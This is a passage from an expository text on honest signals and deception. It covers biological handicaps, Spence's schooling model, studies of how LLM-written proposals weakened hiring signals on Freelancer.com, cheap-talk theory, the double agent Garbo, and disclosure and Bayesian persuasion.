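Other biologists were sceptical for years, because the young inherit the burden along with the quality and early mathematical models, including one by John Maynard Smith, gave the idea little support. Alan Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) changed many minds. In his model, a male's fitness depends on his quality, how much he displays, and the quality females infer from the display. Grafen assumed that display lowers fitness, that a better opinion from females raises it, and that the fitness lost by displaying slightly more, relative to the fitness gained from a slightly better opinion, is smaller for better males. He found a stable outcome in which better males display more, females infer quality correctly, and a given display lowers fitness more for worse males. The third assumption plays the same role as Spence's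 assumption that schooling costs abler people less.

Many biologists took this as proof that honest signals must burden the animals that send them. Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom argued in *Cost and Conflict in Animal Signals and Human Language* (2001) that this doesn't follow. The harm an animal would suffer for lying deters it from lying, and an honest animal need not suffer that harm. If others punish false signals, true ones can be almost no burden to send.

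One species of paper wasp has a signal of strength that seems easy to fake but draws aggression when faked. Wasps with more broken-up black markings on their faces tend to be dominant, and the pigment can't take much to make. In *A Socially Enforced Signal of Quality in a Paper Wasp* (2004), Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale painted the faces of some wasps so that the markings no longer matched their strength, then staged contests between strangers. Losers with altered markings received considerably more aggression from the winner than losers whose faces had been painted without changing the pattern.

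Dustin Penn and Számadó went further in *The Handicap Principle* (2020) and called the principle erroneous. On their reading, Zahavi claimed that selection favours waste because waste keeps signals honest. In Grafen's model, selection does not favour waste. Each male invests as much in his display as benefits him given his condition, and males in better condition can invest more. Penn and Számadó complain that researchers spent decades measuring how much energy animals use on their displays, when the theory depends on what a male of lower quality would lose by copying those displays.

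Defenders can point to *A General Model of Biological Signals* (2018), in which Jay Biernaskie, Jennifer Perry and Grafen conclude that an ordinary trait evolves into an exaggerated one when a low-quality male would lose only a little by matching a better male's trait. Better males then have to go beyond what would otherwise suit them in order to stand out. Similarly, Spence's able workers have to buy more than one unit of useless schooling because less would not deter the others. Sobel shows that in the standard model every type except the lowest signals more than would otherwise suit it.

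Some signals really are wasteful, and Penn and Számadó's criticism applies mainly to the claim that the waste makes them honest. Honest sources have to put a lot of resources into a signal if having to produce it is the only thing that deters liars, but not if fights, fines or lost customers deter them. In either case, the size of the antlers or the tuition bill is a poor guide to whether the signal is honest.

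### Traits that a source cannot fake

Some traits need no deterrent against faking, because they depend physically on the quality itself. A large male toad has a deeper croak than a small one, and a small toad cannot match it however hard he tries. In *Deep Croaks and Fighting Assessment in Toads*, Nicholas Davies and Tim Halliday (1978) had silenced males defend a female while recorded croaks played beside them. Rival males attacked less when the recording was deep.

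Even a signal physically linked to body size may leave some room for exaggeration. Tecumseh Fitch and David Reby (2001), in *The Descended Larynx Is Not Uniquely Human*, found that red deer stags pull the larynx down towards the breastbone as they roar. This lengthens the vocal tract and makes a stag sound bigger than he is. But the breastbone stops the larynx from going any lower, and if all stags stretch as far as they can, the bigger stag still sounds bigger. A listener would misjudge which stag is bigger only by comparing one that stretches with one that doesn't.

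Sobel treats the limiting case as a game with verifiable information, in which each type has a signal that only that type can send. Tests of ability come close to this in one direction, since people can easily pretend they can't solve an equation but can't solve one that is beyond them.

For people, a trait can be impossible to fake in practice because faking it costs too much. Spence borrowed the words "signal" and "index" from Jervis, and used "index" for characteristics that an applicant cannot change, such as age. He added that owning a house can work like an index when someone applies for a loan. Anyone could buy a house to look creditworthy, but the house costs far more than the loan is worth, so the lender can assume that nobody bought one for that purpose.

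An unfakeable trait is evidence only of the thing it depends on. A toad's deep croak shows that he is large, but not whether he is healthy. Whether a trait can be faked also depends on the means the source has. No toad could fake a deeper croak than his size allows, but Davies and Halliday faked one with a loudspeaker.

### What a deceiver would pay and an honest source would not

These cases lead to a working test. The reader asks what a deceiver would have to pay for the trace that an honest source would not, and compares the difference with what the deceiver stands to gain. Let G be the gain from a favourable reading, H the cost of the trace to an honest source and D its cost to a deceiver, including any penalties. If both gain the same amount, the trace separates them when:

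H < G < D

In Spence's model, G is 1, H is y*/2 and D is y*, so y* must again lie between 1 and 2. The condition doesn't include the total spent on the trace. The Allies' bombing of Calais was expensive, but D was still far below what they gained by misleading the Germans.

A warranty can be an honest signal of reliability even if it costs a good maker little. Suppose a maker of washing machines can charge £60 more per machine if buyers believe its machines are reliable. Repairs cost £400, and 2% of good machines break down under warranty, against 30% of bad ones. Promising free repairs then costs a good maker £8 per machine and a bad maker £120, so only the good maker gains by offering them. The printed promise looks the same from either maker and costs pennies to print. The warranty stops being a useful signal if buyers rarely claim. If only a third of buyers with a broken machine claim,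 the promise costs a bad maker £40 per machine, so he gains £20 per machine by offering it too. A maker who plans to close the business before the claims arrive pays even less.

A deposit takes a larger outlay but works the same way. Suppose getting a particular flat is worth £400 to any tenant, and the landlord asks for £1,000, which he will keep if the tenant damages the flat. A careful tenant with a 5% chance of causing damage expects to lose £50 and accepts, while a careless one with a 70% chance expects to lose £700 and looks elsewhere. A fee that the landlord always keeps wouldn't separate them, because both would pay £300 and neither would pay £500. A deposit has the same problem if the landlord is known for inventing damage, since both kinds of tenant then expect to lose it.

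The quality that the reader cares about also has to be what makes the trace easier for some sources to produce than for others. If a careful tenant has no savings, raising £1,000 may be harder for her than for a careless tenant with rich parents, and the landlord ends up selecting for wealth. The same objection applies to diplomas wherever fees are a bigger obstacle than the exams.

An expensive advertisement is the hardest of the three to interpret, because a £1 million campaign costs the same whether the product is good or bad. It can still be evidence of quality if customers come back for a good product, because the maker of a good product then earns more from the same campaign. Suppose the campaign brings in 100,000 buyers and each purchase earns £6. If the product is bad and nobody returns, the maker earns £600,000, a loss of £400,000 after paying for the campaign. If the product is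 good and buyers return twice on average, the maker earns £1.8 million, a profit of £800,000. But if each purchase earns £12, the maker of the bad product also profits, and a buyer can infer only that the firm had £1 million to spend. The cost of the campaign is also weak evidence of quality when people buy the product only once, as with a souvenir or a ticket to a film on its opening night.

### When writing a good application became free

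A change in technology can remove the difference between H and D within months. For years, a letter tailored to a particular job showed that the applicant had read the advertisement and thought about the work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write such a letter in seconds. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how this affected hiring on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them.

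Their sample contains about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications. Each application consists of a price and a short written proposal. The site recorded when a freelancer opened the job page and when she submitted her proposal, so the researchers could estimate how long she had worked on it. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. It kept records of who used the tool, but employers could not see them.

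To measure how closely a proposal was tailored to the job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score it on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the writer had understood the task, and counted double. The other four were about general matters such as experience and clear English. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no points for tailoring. On a sample that people also scored, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

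Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers valued tailored proposals highly. A proposal tailored one standard deviation better than average raised a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as lowering her price by $25.67. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because the same freelancer tailored a proposal better when she spent longer on it, and freelancers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On average, freelancers spent only about a minute and a half reading the job description and writing the proposal. But the evidence fits Spence's model, in which even a small effort can distinguish better workers from worse ones if it is smaller for the better ones.

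In the later part of the sample, from late March 2024, the same improvement in a proposal was worth only $14.85. Proposals written with the site's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, on a scale up to 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, the ones that took more time tended to score lower. Scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell a well-tailored proposal from a poor one, but the difference no longer predicted who would do the job well.

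| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut with the same effect as a one standard deviation better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result per extra point of score, other things equal | 1.6 percentage points | 0.25 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Rise in that chance when freelancers spend longer | clear | clear, slightly smaller |

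The last row explains the collapse. Effort still predicted good work, but employers cannot see effort and could no longer infer it from the proposal. The later five-star figures come from only 1,659 hires, so chance could hide a small remaining effect, but even the upper end of the usual margin of error is less than half the earlier estimate.

Employers began giving less weight to tailoring soon after ChatGPT's release, and less still once the site had its own tool. But discounting the proposals didn't restore the information that tailoring used to provide.

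### How much damage the loss did

To estimate the consequences, Galdin and Silbert built a version of Spence's model, fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT, and simulated the same market with no written signals at all. In the simulation, employers hire freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning price falls by about 5%. Employers as a group are almost exactly as well off, because lower prices make up for worse workers. Freelancers are worse off, and the able ones who charge more lose the most.

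These percentages come from a simulation, not from observed changes in hiring. The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information, whereas employers in the 2024 market still gave them some weight. It also infers each freelancer's ability, which nobody observed, from the time and price they chose, on the assumption that effort is easier for more able freelancers. The five-star ratings give that assumption some independent support, but only for people whom employers hired. Other conditions changed too, with the average number of applications per job rising from 29 to 63, and the researchers could not tell who had used ChatGPT outside the site.

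In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) use data from the same site and also conclude that cover letters became less informative, but they find no evidence that overall matching rates or wages changed. The matching result is fairly easy to reconcile with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, because their simulated hiring rate falls by only 1.5% and their main result concerns which freelancers get the work, which a matching rate doesn't measure. The wage result is harder to reconcile, because wages fall in the simulation. One possible explanation is that employers switched to other evidence, such as ratings and past jobs. But by Galdin and Silbert's estimate, the characteristics they grouped freelancers by, including reputation and country, account for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

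### Who gains most from the help

AI writing tools can make a text a better or worse signal of its writer's expertise. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) show in a model that the effect depends on whether experts or non-experts gain more from the tool. If it lifts non-experts to the level of experts, readers can no longer tell them apart. If experts gain much more, because they know what to ask for and can spot the mistakes, the gap widens and readers judge expertise better than before.

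In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches. Each wrote about a field they had worked in and a field they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT's help. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience judged whether the writers were experts, knowing which texts had involved ChatGPT. When writers had access to ChatGPT, the evaluators made 4 to 9% more errors on average. But the evaluators became more accurate when judging writers from countries where English is not the main language, because experts in that group gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts did.

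The average loss is modest, but real losses could be larger. Every ChatGPT version in the experiment began as its writer's own draft, so it probably still contained some of the writer's knowledge. The study also used the 2023 version of ChatGPT. If newer systems need less guidance from the user, experts have less of an advantage in using them.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved the cover letters of weaker applicants most. The model by Cowgill and colleagues predicts a loss of information in this case. The better letters brought no extra interview invitations, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using the tools, they valued good letters written by people more highly, though they can act on that preference only if they can tell which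 letters those are.

An older kind of writing help had a different result. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a field experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which jobseekers got help from software that did not generate text. Employers hired more of them, at higher wages, and showed no sign of being less satisfied afterwards. The results probably differ because employers were using the text for different purposes. Correcting an applicant's grammar helps an employer who wants to understand what the applicant can do, and does little harm unless the employer treats the grammar itself as a sign of ability.

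Recent theory gives less reason to expect that reading applications more cleverly will fix the problem. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) proves that as applicants differ more and more in how well they can manipulate their reports, no rule for choosing among the reports, however complicated or randomised, can give the employer a lasting advantage. The landlord who selected for savings had the same problem, because the differences he saw came increasingly from something other than the quality he wanted.

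People may also have less reason to acquire the quality. Spence worried that people would get too much schooling, but *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) describes a model by Cetemen and Ozdenoren in which workers of every type invest too little in their skills. Workers in the model can sell AI-made output on the side, and effort stops signalling ability.

Employers can still look for evidence that is hard to fake. In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators who knew that a writer had used ChatGPT were 6 to 9% more willing to pay for something beyond the text, such as a background check. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which let an employer see the work before committing to more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* also cites a study by Jabarian and Reshidi in which applicants could choose between an AI interviewer and a human one. Stronger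 and weaker applicants chose differently, so their choices gave employers some of the information that the applications no longer provided.

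## Reading statements and a record of past accuracy

An application that anyone can produce in seconds is close to cheap talk, like the bare claims of ability from which the employer in Spence's model could learn nothing. But statements that take little effort can still be reliable. For example, travellers are usually right to believe a stranger who gives them directions to the station.

Sobel points out that free talk can be informative only if sources in different hidden states want different responses from the reader. A patient with a torn shoulder and a patient with a trapped nerve need different treatments, so neither gains by describing the other's symptoms to a physiotherapist. But job applicants all want to be hired, whatever their ability, so free talk about their ability can't be informative.

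Shared interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it. A source that listeners ignore has no reason to choose its words with care, and listeners are right to ignore words chosen carelessly. Economists call this a "babbling" equilibrium. It exists in every cheap-talk game, even when both sides want exactly the same thing.

### When the source wants a slightly higher figure

Many sources want the reader to be roughly right but to err slightly in the source's favour. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a source can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

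Suppose an engineer knows what a bridge repair will cost. The council knows only that the cost lies between nothing and £1 million, with every figure equally likely. Call the true cost t, in millions of pounds. The council wants to budget t, and the engineer wants it to budget t + b, where b is her bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the budget and the figure it wanted, and both sides know b. Let b be 0.1, so she always wants the budget to be £100,000 above the true cost.

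If the council believed whatever figure she gave, she would add £100,000 to the true one. If the council learned to subtract £100,000, she would add £200,000, so the council would have no reliable way to interpret any exact figure she gave.

A vaguer message can. Suppose she says only whether t is below or above some cut-off x. The council's best guess is then the middle of the range, which is x/2 after "below" and (1 + x)/2 after "above". An engineer whose true figure is exactly x must be indifferent between the two messages, or engineers with figures just to one side of x would switch. Since she wants x + b, that has to lie halfway between the council's two guesses:

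x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the council budgets £150,000 after "below" and £650,000 after "above". An engineer whose repair will cost £250,000 would like a budget of £350,000. She truthfully reports "below", because that budget is £200,000 less than she wants, while the budget for "above" is £300,000 more than she wants. The two budgets are too far apart for her to exaggerate slightly.

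A third message would make small exaggerations possible again. Suppose the council divides the range into equal thirds and budgets £167,000, £500,000 or £833,000. An engineer with a £300,000 repair wants £400,000, so she says "middle" instead of "low". Everyone with a figure above £233,000 does better by avoiding "low". The council then lowers its guess for each message, which tempts still more engineers to move up. If the two sides keep adjusting in turn, the cut-off for saying "low" falls to £158,000, then to £102,000, and by the seventh round nobody says it. Two messages remain, and the cut-off between them settles at £300,000.

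In general, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Bias b | Most messages that survive | Cut-offs | Council's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.02 to 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. At a bias of 0.25, the cut-off reaches zero and the council learns nothing from what the engineer says, even though they still agree that expensive repairs should get more money than cheap ones.

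Messages against the source's interest are also more precise. When b is 0.1, "below" narrows the cost to a range of £300,000, while "above" leaves a range of £700,000, so the council learns more when its engineer calls a repair cheap than when she calls it expensive.

The engineer suffers from the vagueness too. The budget she gets typically differs from the one she wants by about £200,000. If she could bind herself to report exact figures, the council would always budget £100,000 less than she wanted, and she would be better off. But the council would not believe her promise, because she would break it as soon as she knew the figure. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, reports reveal only a range between cut-offs, as hers do. In 2021 Haruki Kono and Michihiro Kandori corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, leaving the theorem unchanged.

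A reader can sometimes learn more from a biased source by asking a different question. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh showing that comparisons can be credible when absolute claims are not. An engineer who wants extra money for two bridges gains nothing by exaggerating both when the council asks only which is in worse condition. Asking a second engineer can also help, as long as both biases are small compared with the range of possible budgets. If the two reports disagree, the council can choose a budget that leaves each engineer worse off than if both had told the truth.

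### More truth and more trust than the theory predicts

Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang tested the model on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The figures below come from their 2003 working paper, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, published in a journal in 2006. In each round, a computer showed one student, the sender, a number drawn at random from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender sent a message about it to a second student, the receiver, who then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number. Senders earned most if the receiver's choice was above the true number by a fixed amount, the bias, which both players knew. No two students met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

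Theory allows complete honesty at a bias of 0.5, but at a bias of 4 it predicts that messages are meaningless and that receivers ignore them and always choose 5. The results changed in the predicted direction, but by much less. As the bias rose from 0.5 to 4, the correlation between the true number and the message fell from 0.92 to 0.39, rather than from 1 to 0 as theory predicts. The correlation between the message and the receiver's choice fell from 0.97 to 0.54, rather than to the predicted 0.

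The 580 rounds with a bias of 4 show who gained from the extra honesty.

| Message | Times sent | Average true number | Receivers' average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Senders said "9" more than half of the time, as expected of people who wanted a high guess. But they said it more often when the number really was high, so the message carried some information. Receivers gave it too much weight, and most would have done better to ignore the messages. They earned 65.8 points a round on average, and would have earned about 71.6 by choosing 5 every time. A receiver who knew how often each message went with each number, and chose accordingly, would have earned about 77.

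Cai and Wang explain this by differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders told the truth, and some receivers believed them. Other senders expected to be believed and added exactly 4, which is why 44% of the "5" messages came from senders who had seen a 1. Some receivers expected that and subtracted 4. About three quarters of the students fitted a type in this sequence. The extra trust persisted when senders had only a 90% reliable view of the number, so deference to a well-informed sender doesn't seem to explain it. Lafky, Lai and Lim contrast explanations based on limited strategic thinking with those based on preferences, such as a dislike of lying.

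*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports two patterns that recur across 25 years of these experiments. Less information gets through as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, and senders exaggerate by adding something to the truth rather than by giving vague ranges. Readers outside the laboratory therefore have some reason to give weight to a claim from a stranger with a stake in the matter, even where the theory gives it none. They should also expect to give it too much weight, especially when the stranger would like the claim to be true.

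The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The students played for tens of dollars in an unfamiliar game, whereas a press officer or a salesman makes the same kind of claim every week. Cai and Wang found no sign of learning over 31 rounds, but in Minozzi and Woon (2016) two senders competed to influence one receiver, and exaggeration grew until communication broke down. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese students, found behaviour closer to the theory when the game had only three possible states. Practised sources in a simple situation may match the theory more closely still. Laboratory receivers also know the sender's bias exactly, while a council may have to guess how much its engineer favours large budgets.

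### Why a hostile source tells the truth

Readers who use the same source repeatedly can check its earlier statements. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a reader who doesn't know whether a source is a friend or an enemy and can judge it only by its past behaviour. A source becomes credible by being repeatedly accurate and useful. This gives an enemy a reason to be accurate and useful too, until a lie is worth more to it than the credibility it would lose.

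Suppose a hostile source gains 1 when the reader believes its lie about a routine matter and 50 when the lie is about a decisive one. It loses 1 each time it tells the truth about a routine matter, because the truth helps the reader. After one lie is exposed, nobody will believe the source again. A source that lies at the first opportunity gains 1, while one that tells the truth about ten routine matters and then lies about a decisive one loses 10 and gains 50.

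Suppose half of all sources are friendly and always tell the truth. Of the hostile half, nine in ten wait to lie until the eleventh report, which is the decisive one, and the rest lie somewhere in the first ten. Before any reports arrive, the reader should put the chance that the decisive report will be true at 50%. Ten accurate reports rule out the hostile sources that lie early, which were 5% of all sources, and leave 50 friendly sources for every 45 hostile ones. The chance that the decisive report is true is then 50/95, or 52.6%.

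A reader who assumes that enemies lie at random half the time will reach a very different figure. For that reader, each accurate report doubles the odds that the source is a friend, so ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024, and the chance that the eleventh is true comes out at about 99.95%. This is the same error that made ten passed inspections look like overwhelming evidence for a restaurant with a cleaning crew on call. The record would still be useful if the eleventh report were routine instead of decisive. The reader could then rely on it, because every source the record hasn't ruled out, hostile or not, tells the truth on routine matters.

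If all enemies waited for a decisive report before lying, readers would distrust decisive reports and fully believe routine ones, and an enemy might then do better to lie early. In equilibrium, some enemies therefore lie early, so a clean record is some evidence that a source is not an enemy.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested how people judge messages from a sender whose past accuracy they know. Each receiver played twenty rounds with one sender and learned after each round whether the message had been true. Depending on the variant, 10% or 20% of the senders were computers that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver's guess was from the truth. The fifth round counted five or ten times as much as any other round.

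About a quarter of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round. Equilibrium theory predicts between 8% and 18%, depending on the variant. The tactic earned more than any other the researchers observed, because most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more cautious in the fifth round. The experimenters had told receivers that human senders lie half of the time on average. A receiver who took this to mean half of the time in every round, and knew that 20% of senders were computers that always told the truth, would put the chance of a true fifth message at 90% after four true ones. But because a quarter of the human senders used the tactic, the receiver was about as likely to be facing a sender about to lie as a computer.

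All of this assumes that the reader finds out whether earlier reports were true. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that without such checks, even an endless series of reports may not settle a question if the source's motives are in doubt. For example, a source might receive a stream of clues about a yes-or-no question, each 75% reliable, and report "yes" 75% of the time. Either the source is honest and the answer is yes, or it is reversing every clue and the answer is no. A reader who began with no view on the question and 70% confidence that the source was honest will end up 70% confident of "yes", and more reports will not change that.

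### Garbo and the Pas de Calais

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated the Nazis, persuaded German military intelligence in 1941 to send him to Britain as a spy. He went to Lisbon instead and made up his reports with the help of guidebooks. In 1942 the British took him on as a double agent and brought him to London, where MI5, the security service, gave him the code name Garbo. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented more than twenty sub-agents, and the Germans paid for all of them.

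Much of what Garbo sent was true, because the Germans would soon have stopped believing a spy who was always wrong. The British chose true reports that would do them little harm. Some concerned units and camps that the Germans probably knew about already. Others were important but arrived too late to be useful. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of his imaginary agents supposedly saw a convoy leave the Clyde with ships in Mediterranean camouflage. Garbo reported this in a letter postmarked before the landings, but the British made sure it arrived after them. His German controllers in Madrid regretted the delay and called his last reports "magnificent".

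The Allies repeated the method on a larger scale in 1944. With the agreement of the Allied command, Garbo tried to radio a warning to Madrid at about three in the morning on 6 June, a few hours before the first troops were due to land in Normandy. That was too late for the Germans to make much use of it. Nobody in Madrid answered for several hours, so he could add more detail to the message and later complain bitterly about his German handlers' negligence. He now had a record of predicting the invasion, and the warning had done the Allies almost no harm.

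Garbo used it three days later, in a transmission that began just after midnight on 9 June and lasted about two hours. Michael Howard quotes its conclusion in *Strategic Deception* (1990), a volume of the British official history of wartime intelligence. Garbo said he had consulted his agents and that large forces in south-east England had not joined the fighting. He said he believed Normandy was a diversion meant to draw off German reserves before a decisive attack elsewhere, very probably in the Pas de Calais. Most of those forces belonged to an army group under General Patton that was mostly fictitious.

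The message reached the German high command that evening. An intelligence officer there underlined the passage about a diversion, noted that it confirmed what they already believed, and passed it up to Hitler's headquarters. On 10 June the high command halted an SS armoured division that was due to move from Belgium to Normandy. At the end of July Garbo learned that the Germans had awarded him the Iron Cross.

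Garbo's own contribution is hard to establish. The officer's note shows that the Germans already expected a second landing before they heard from him, and the Allies were feeding that expectation with false radio traffic, bombing around Calais and other double agents. The British controlled practically every German spy in the country, so agreement between those spies was much weaker evidence than it appeared. The high command might have held back the same divisions without Garbo's message, but it plainly treated the message as good evidence because of his record.

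Garbo's record deserved much less weight. A letter can be late because the post is slow or because the spy's controllers hold it back. Suppose reports on major operations arrive too late half of the time from an honest spy and nearly always from a controlled one. An honest spy is then only about half as likely as a controlled one to send an accurate report that arrives too late. Garbo's two most impressive reports, on North Africa and Normandy, both arrived too late, so the odds that he was honest should have fallen to about a quarter of what they had been. These figures are invented, but it's hard to choose plausible ones that make those reports strong evidence in his favour.

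### What the earlier truths cost and how much was at stake

Before relying on a record, a reader should first ask what the source, if hostile, would have lost by sending each accurate report. The loss depends on what the reader could have done with the report on the day it arrived. An enemy would have lost nothing by sending a report that came too late to act on or that told the reader something he already knew. A hostile source would have lost a great deal by giving the Germans a warning that let them sink a troop convoy, but little by giving them a list of regimental badges. The reader should remove any report that an enemy would have lost almost nothing by sending, then count those that remain.

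The reader should also compare the stakes of the earlier reports with those of the present one. Giving away a good deal of real information was worthwhile for the British if it kept German divisions out of Normandy, so even reports that did them some damage wouldn't have proved that Garbo was honest. Past truths are strong evidence only if a hostile source would have lost more by telling them than it could gain from the lie the reader now fears.

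Suppose a new supplier fills ten orders of £200 on time and then asks for £20,000 in advance for a large one. If cheating on the small orders would have earned him £300 more, a fraudster would gladly have given that up for the chance to take £20,000. The ten deliveries are therefore good evidence that he'll deliver another £200 order, but almost no evidence that he'll deliver the large one once he's been paid.

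But the buyer can limit his risk by splitting the large order into twenty payments of £1,000, each due only after the previous delivery has arrived. The supplier can then never run off with more than £1,000. In Sobel's model, the buyer also has a reason to keep offering work, because a supplier who expects years of profitable orders has more to lose by cheating on any one of them. A general can't divide the risk of an enemy invasion this way, so he has to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the spy's reputation.

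## Reading selected records and silence

A record that the reader can check, such as a laboratory result or an audited account, doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. But a source that cannot alter its records can often still choose which ones to show. A tenant looking for a flat may hand over three favourable letters from former landlords, all genuine, and leave out a fourth. The new landlord has to decide how much weight to give the three letters, and how much to give the possibility that another was withheld.

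### Why silence should mean the worst

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that hiding bad records shouldn't work. Suppose used cars worth £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 and £4,000 are equally common, and every seller has a mechanic's report that reveals what the car is worth. Sellers can't alter the report, but they can show it for free or keep it private.

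If every seller hid the report, buyers would offer the average value, £2,500. The owners of the £3,000 and £4,000 cars would do better by showing their reports. Buyers would then know that a car without a report was worth £1,000 or £2,000, and would offer £1,500 for it, so the owner of a £2,000 car would show his report too. Only the £1,000 cars would then be left without reports, so buyers would offer £1,000 for any car without one, and the owner of a £1,000 car would gain nothing by hiding his report.

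Economists call this unravelling. All four sellers want the highest price they can get, so their unsupported claims would be useless, but buyers still learn what every car is worth. This works only if buyers know that the report exists and what the seller wants, and if disclosure is cheap. If showing a report cost £600, the owner of a £2,000 car would rather stay silent and accept £1,500, and buyers could not tell the two worst kinds of car apart.

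### When the source may have nothing to show

Company managers often withhold information, such as their own earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) attributes this reluctance to investors being unable to tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or doesn't have one.

Suppose half of the car sellers never had a mechanic's report and cannot prove it. Out of 800 cars, 400 have no report and are worth £2,500 on average. The other 400 have reports, 100 at each value. If only the owners of £1,000 cars hid their reports, buyers would see 500 cars without one, worth £2,200 on average. The owners of £2,000 cars would then hide theirs too. The average would fall to £2,167, but they would keep hiding their reports because that is still more than £2,000. Owners of cars worth £3,000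 or more would show theirs.

| Share of sellers who have no report | Which reports sellers hide | What buyers pay for a car without a report |
|---|---|---|
| None | £1,000 cars at most | £1,000 |
| 10% | £1,000 cars | £1,462 |
| 50% | £1,000 and £2,000 cars | £2,167 |

Once more than a third of sellers have no report, sellers whose reports value their cars at £2,000 start to withhold them. When half of sellers have no report, buyers pay £2,167 for a silent seller's car, which is what such a car is worth on average. They don't overpay on average, but they can no longer tell which silent sellers are hiding something. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that assuming the worst is a mistake here, because a silent seller may have no information. In this example, two thirds of the silent sellers are hiding nothing.

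A fine for hiding a report would help, but the last few sellers are hard to persuade, because buyers become less suspicious of a missing report as more sellers disclose. If everyone with a report showed it, buyers would pay £2,500 for a car without one, so the owner of a £1,000 car could gain £1,500 by hiding his report. To deter him, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught would have to exceed £1,500.

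A buyer can often do more by finding out whether the report exists. If there is a garage invoice for an inspection, the seller can no longer claim to have no report, and the first row of the table applies again. Similarly, a factory that won't show an accident log it is legally required to keep deserves much more suspicion than a factory that never had to keep a log.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

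Unravelling also depends on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Receivers knew that the sender always had a number to reveal, so senders couldn't use Dye's excuse for silence.

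In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps a 1, and receivers should guess 1 when a sender stays silent. In practice, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. The researchers also asked players what they expected. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and senders who expected higher guesses withheld more. Withholding was therefore a sensible response to receivers who weren't suspicious enough.

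To see how this sustains itself, suppose receivers guess 2.5 when a sender stays silent. Senders then hide every 1 and 2. The hidden numbers average 1.5, so the receivers' guess is one point too high on average. If receivers found this out and lowered their guess to 1.5, only the 1s would be worth hiding, and the next correction would lower the guess to 1.

Receivers can make those corrections only if they learn what the sender withheld. Jin and colleagues found the lack of suspicion when players didn't get repeated feedback, which is rare outside the laboratory. A diner at a restaurant that doesn't display its hygiene rating usually never learns the rating. If the meal doesn't make him ill, he may conclude that the missing rating was nothing to worry about.

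### Choosing the test instead of the result

A source that must reveal every result can still influence the reader by choosing what to test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, the judge knows exactly how it works, and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

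Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates a share x of the innocent. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

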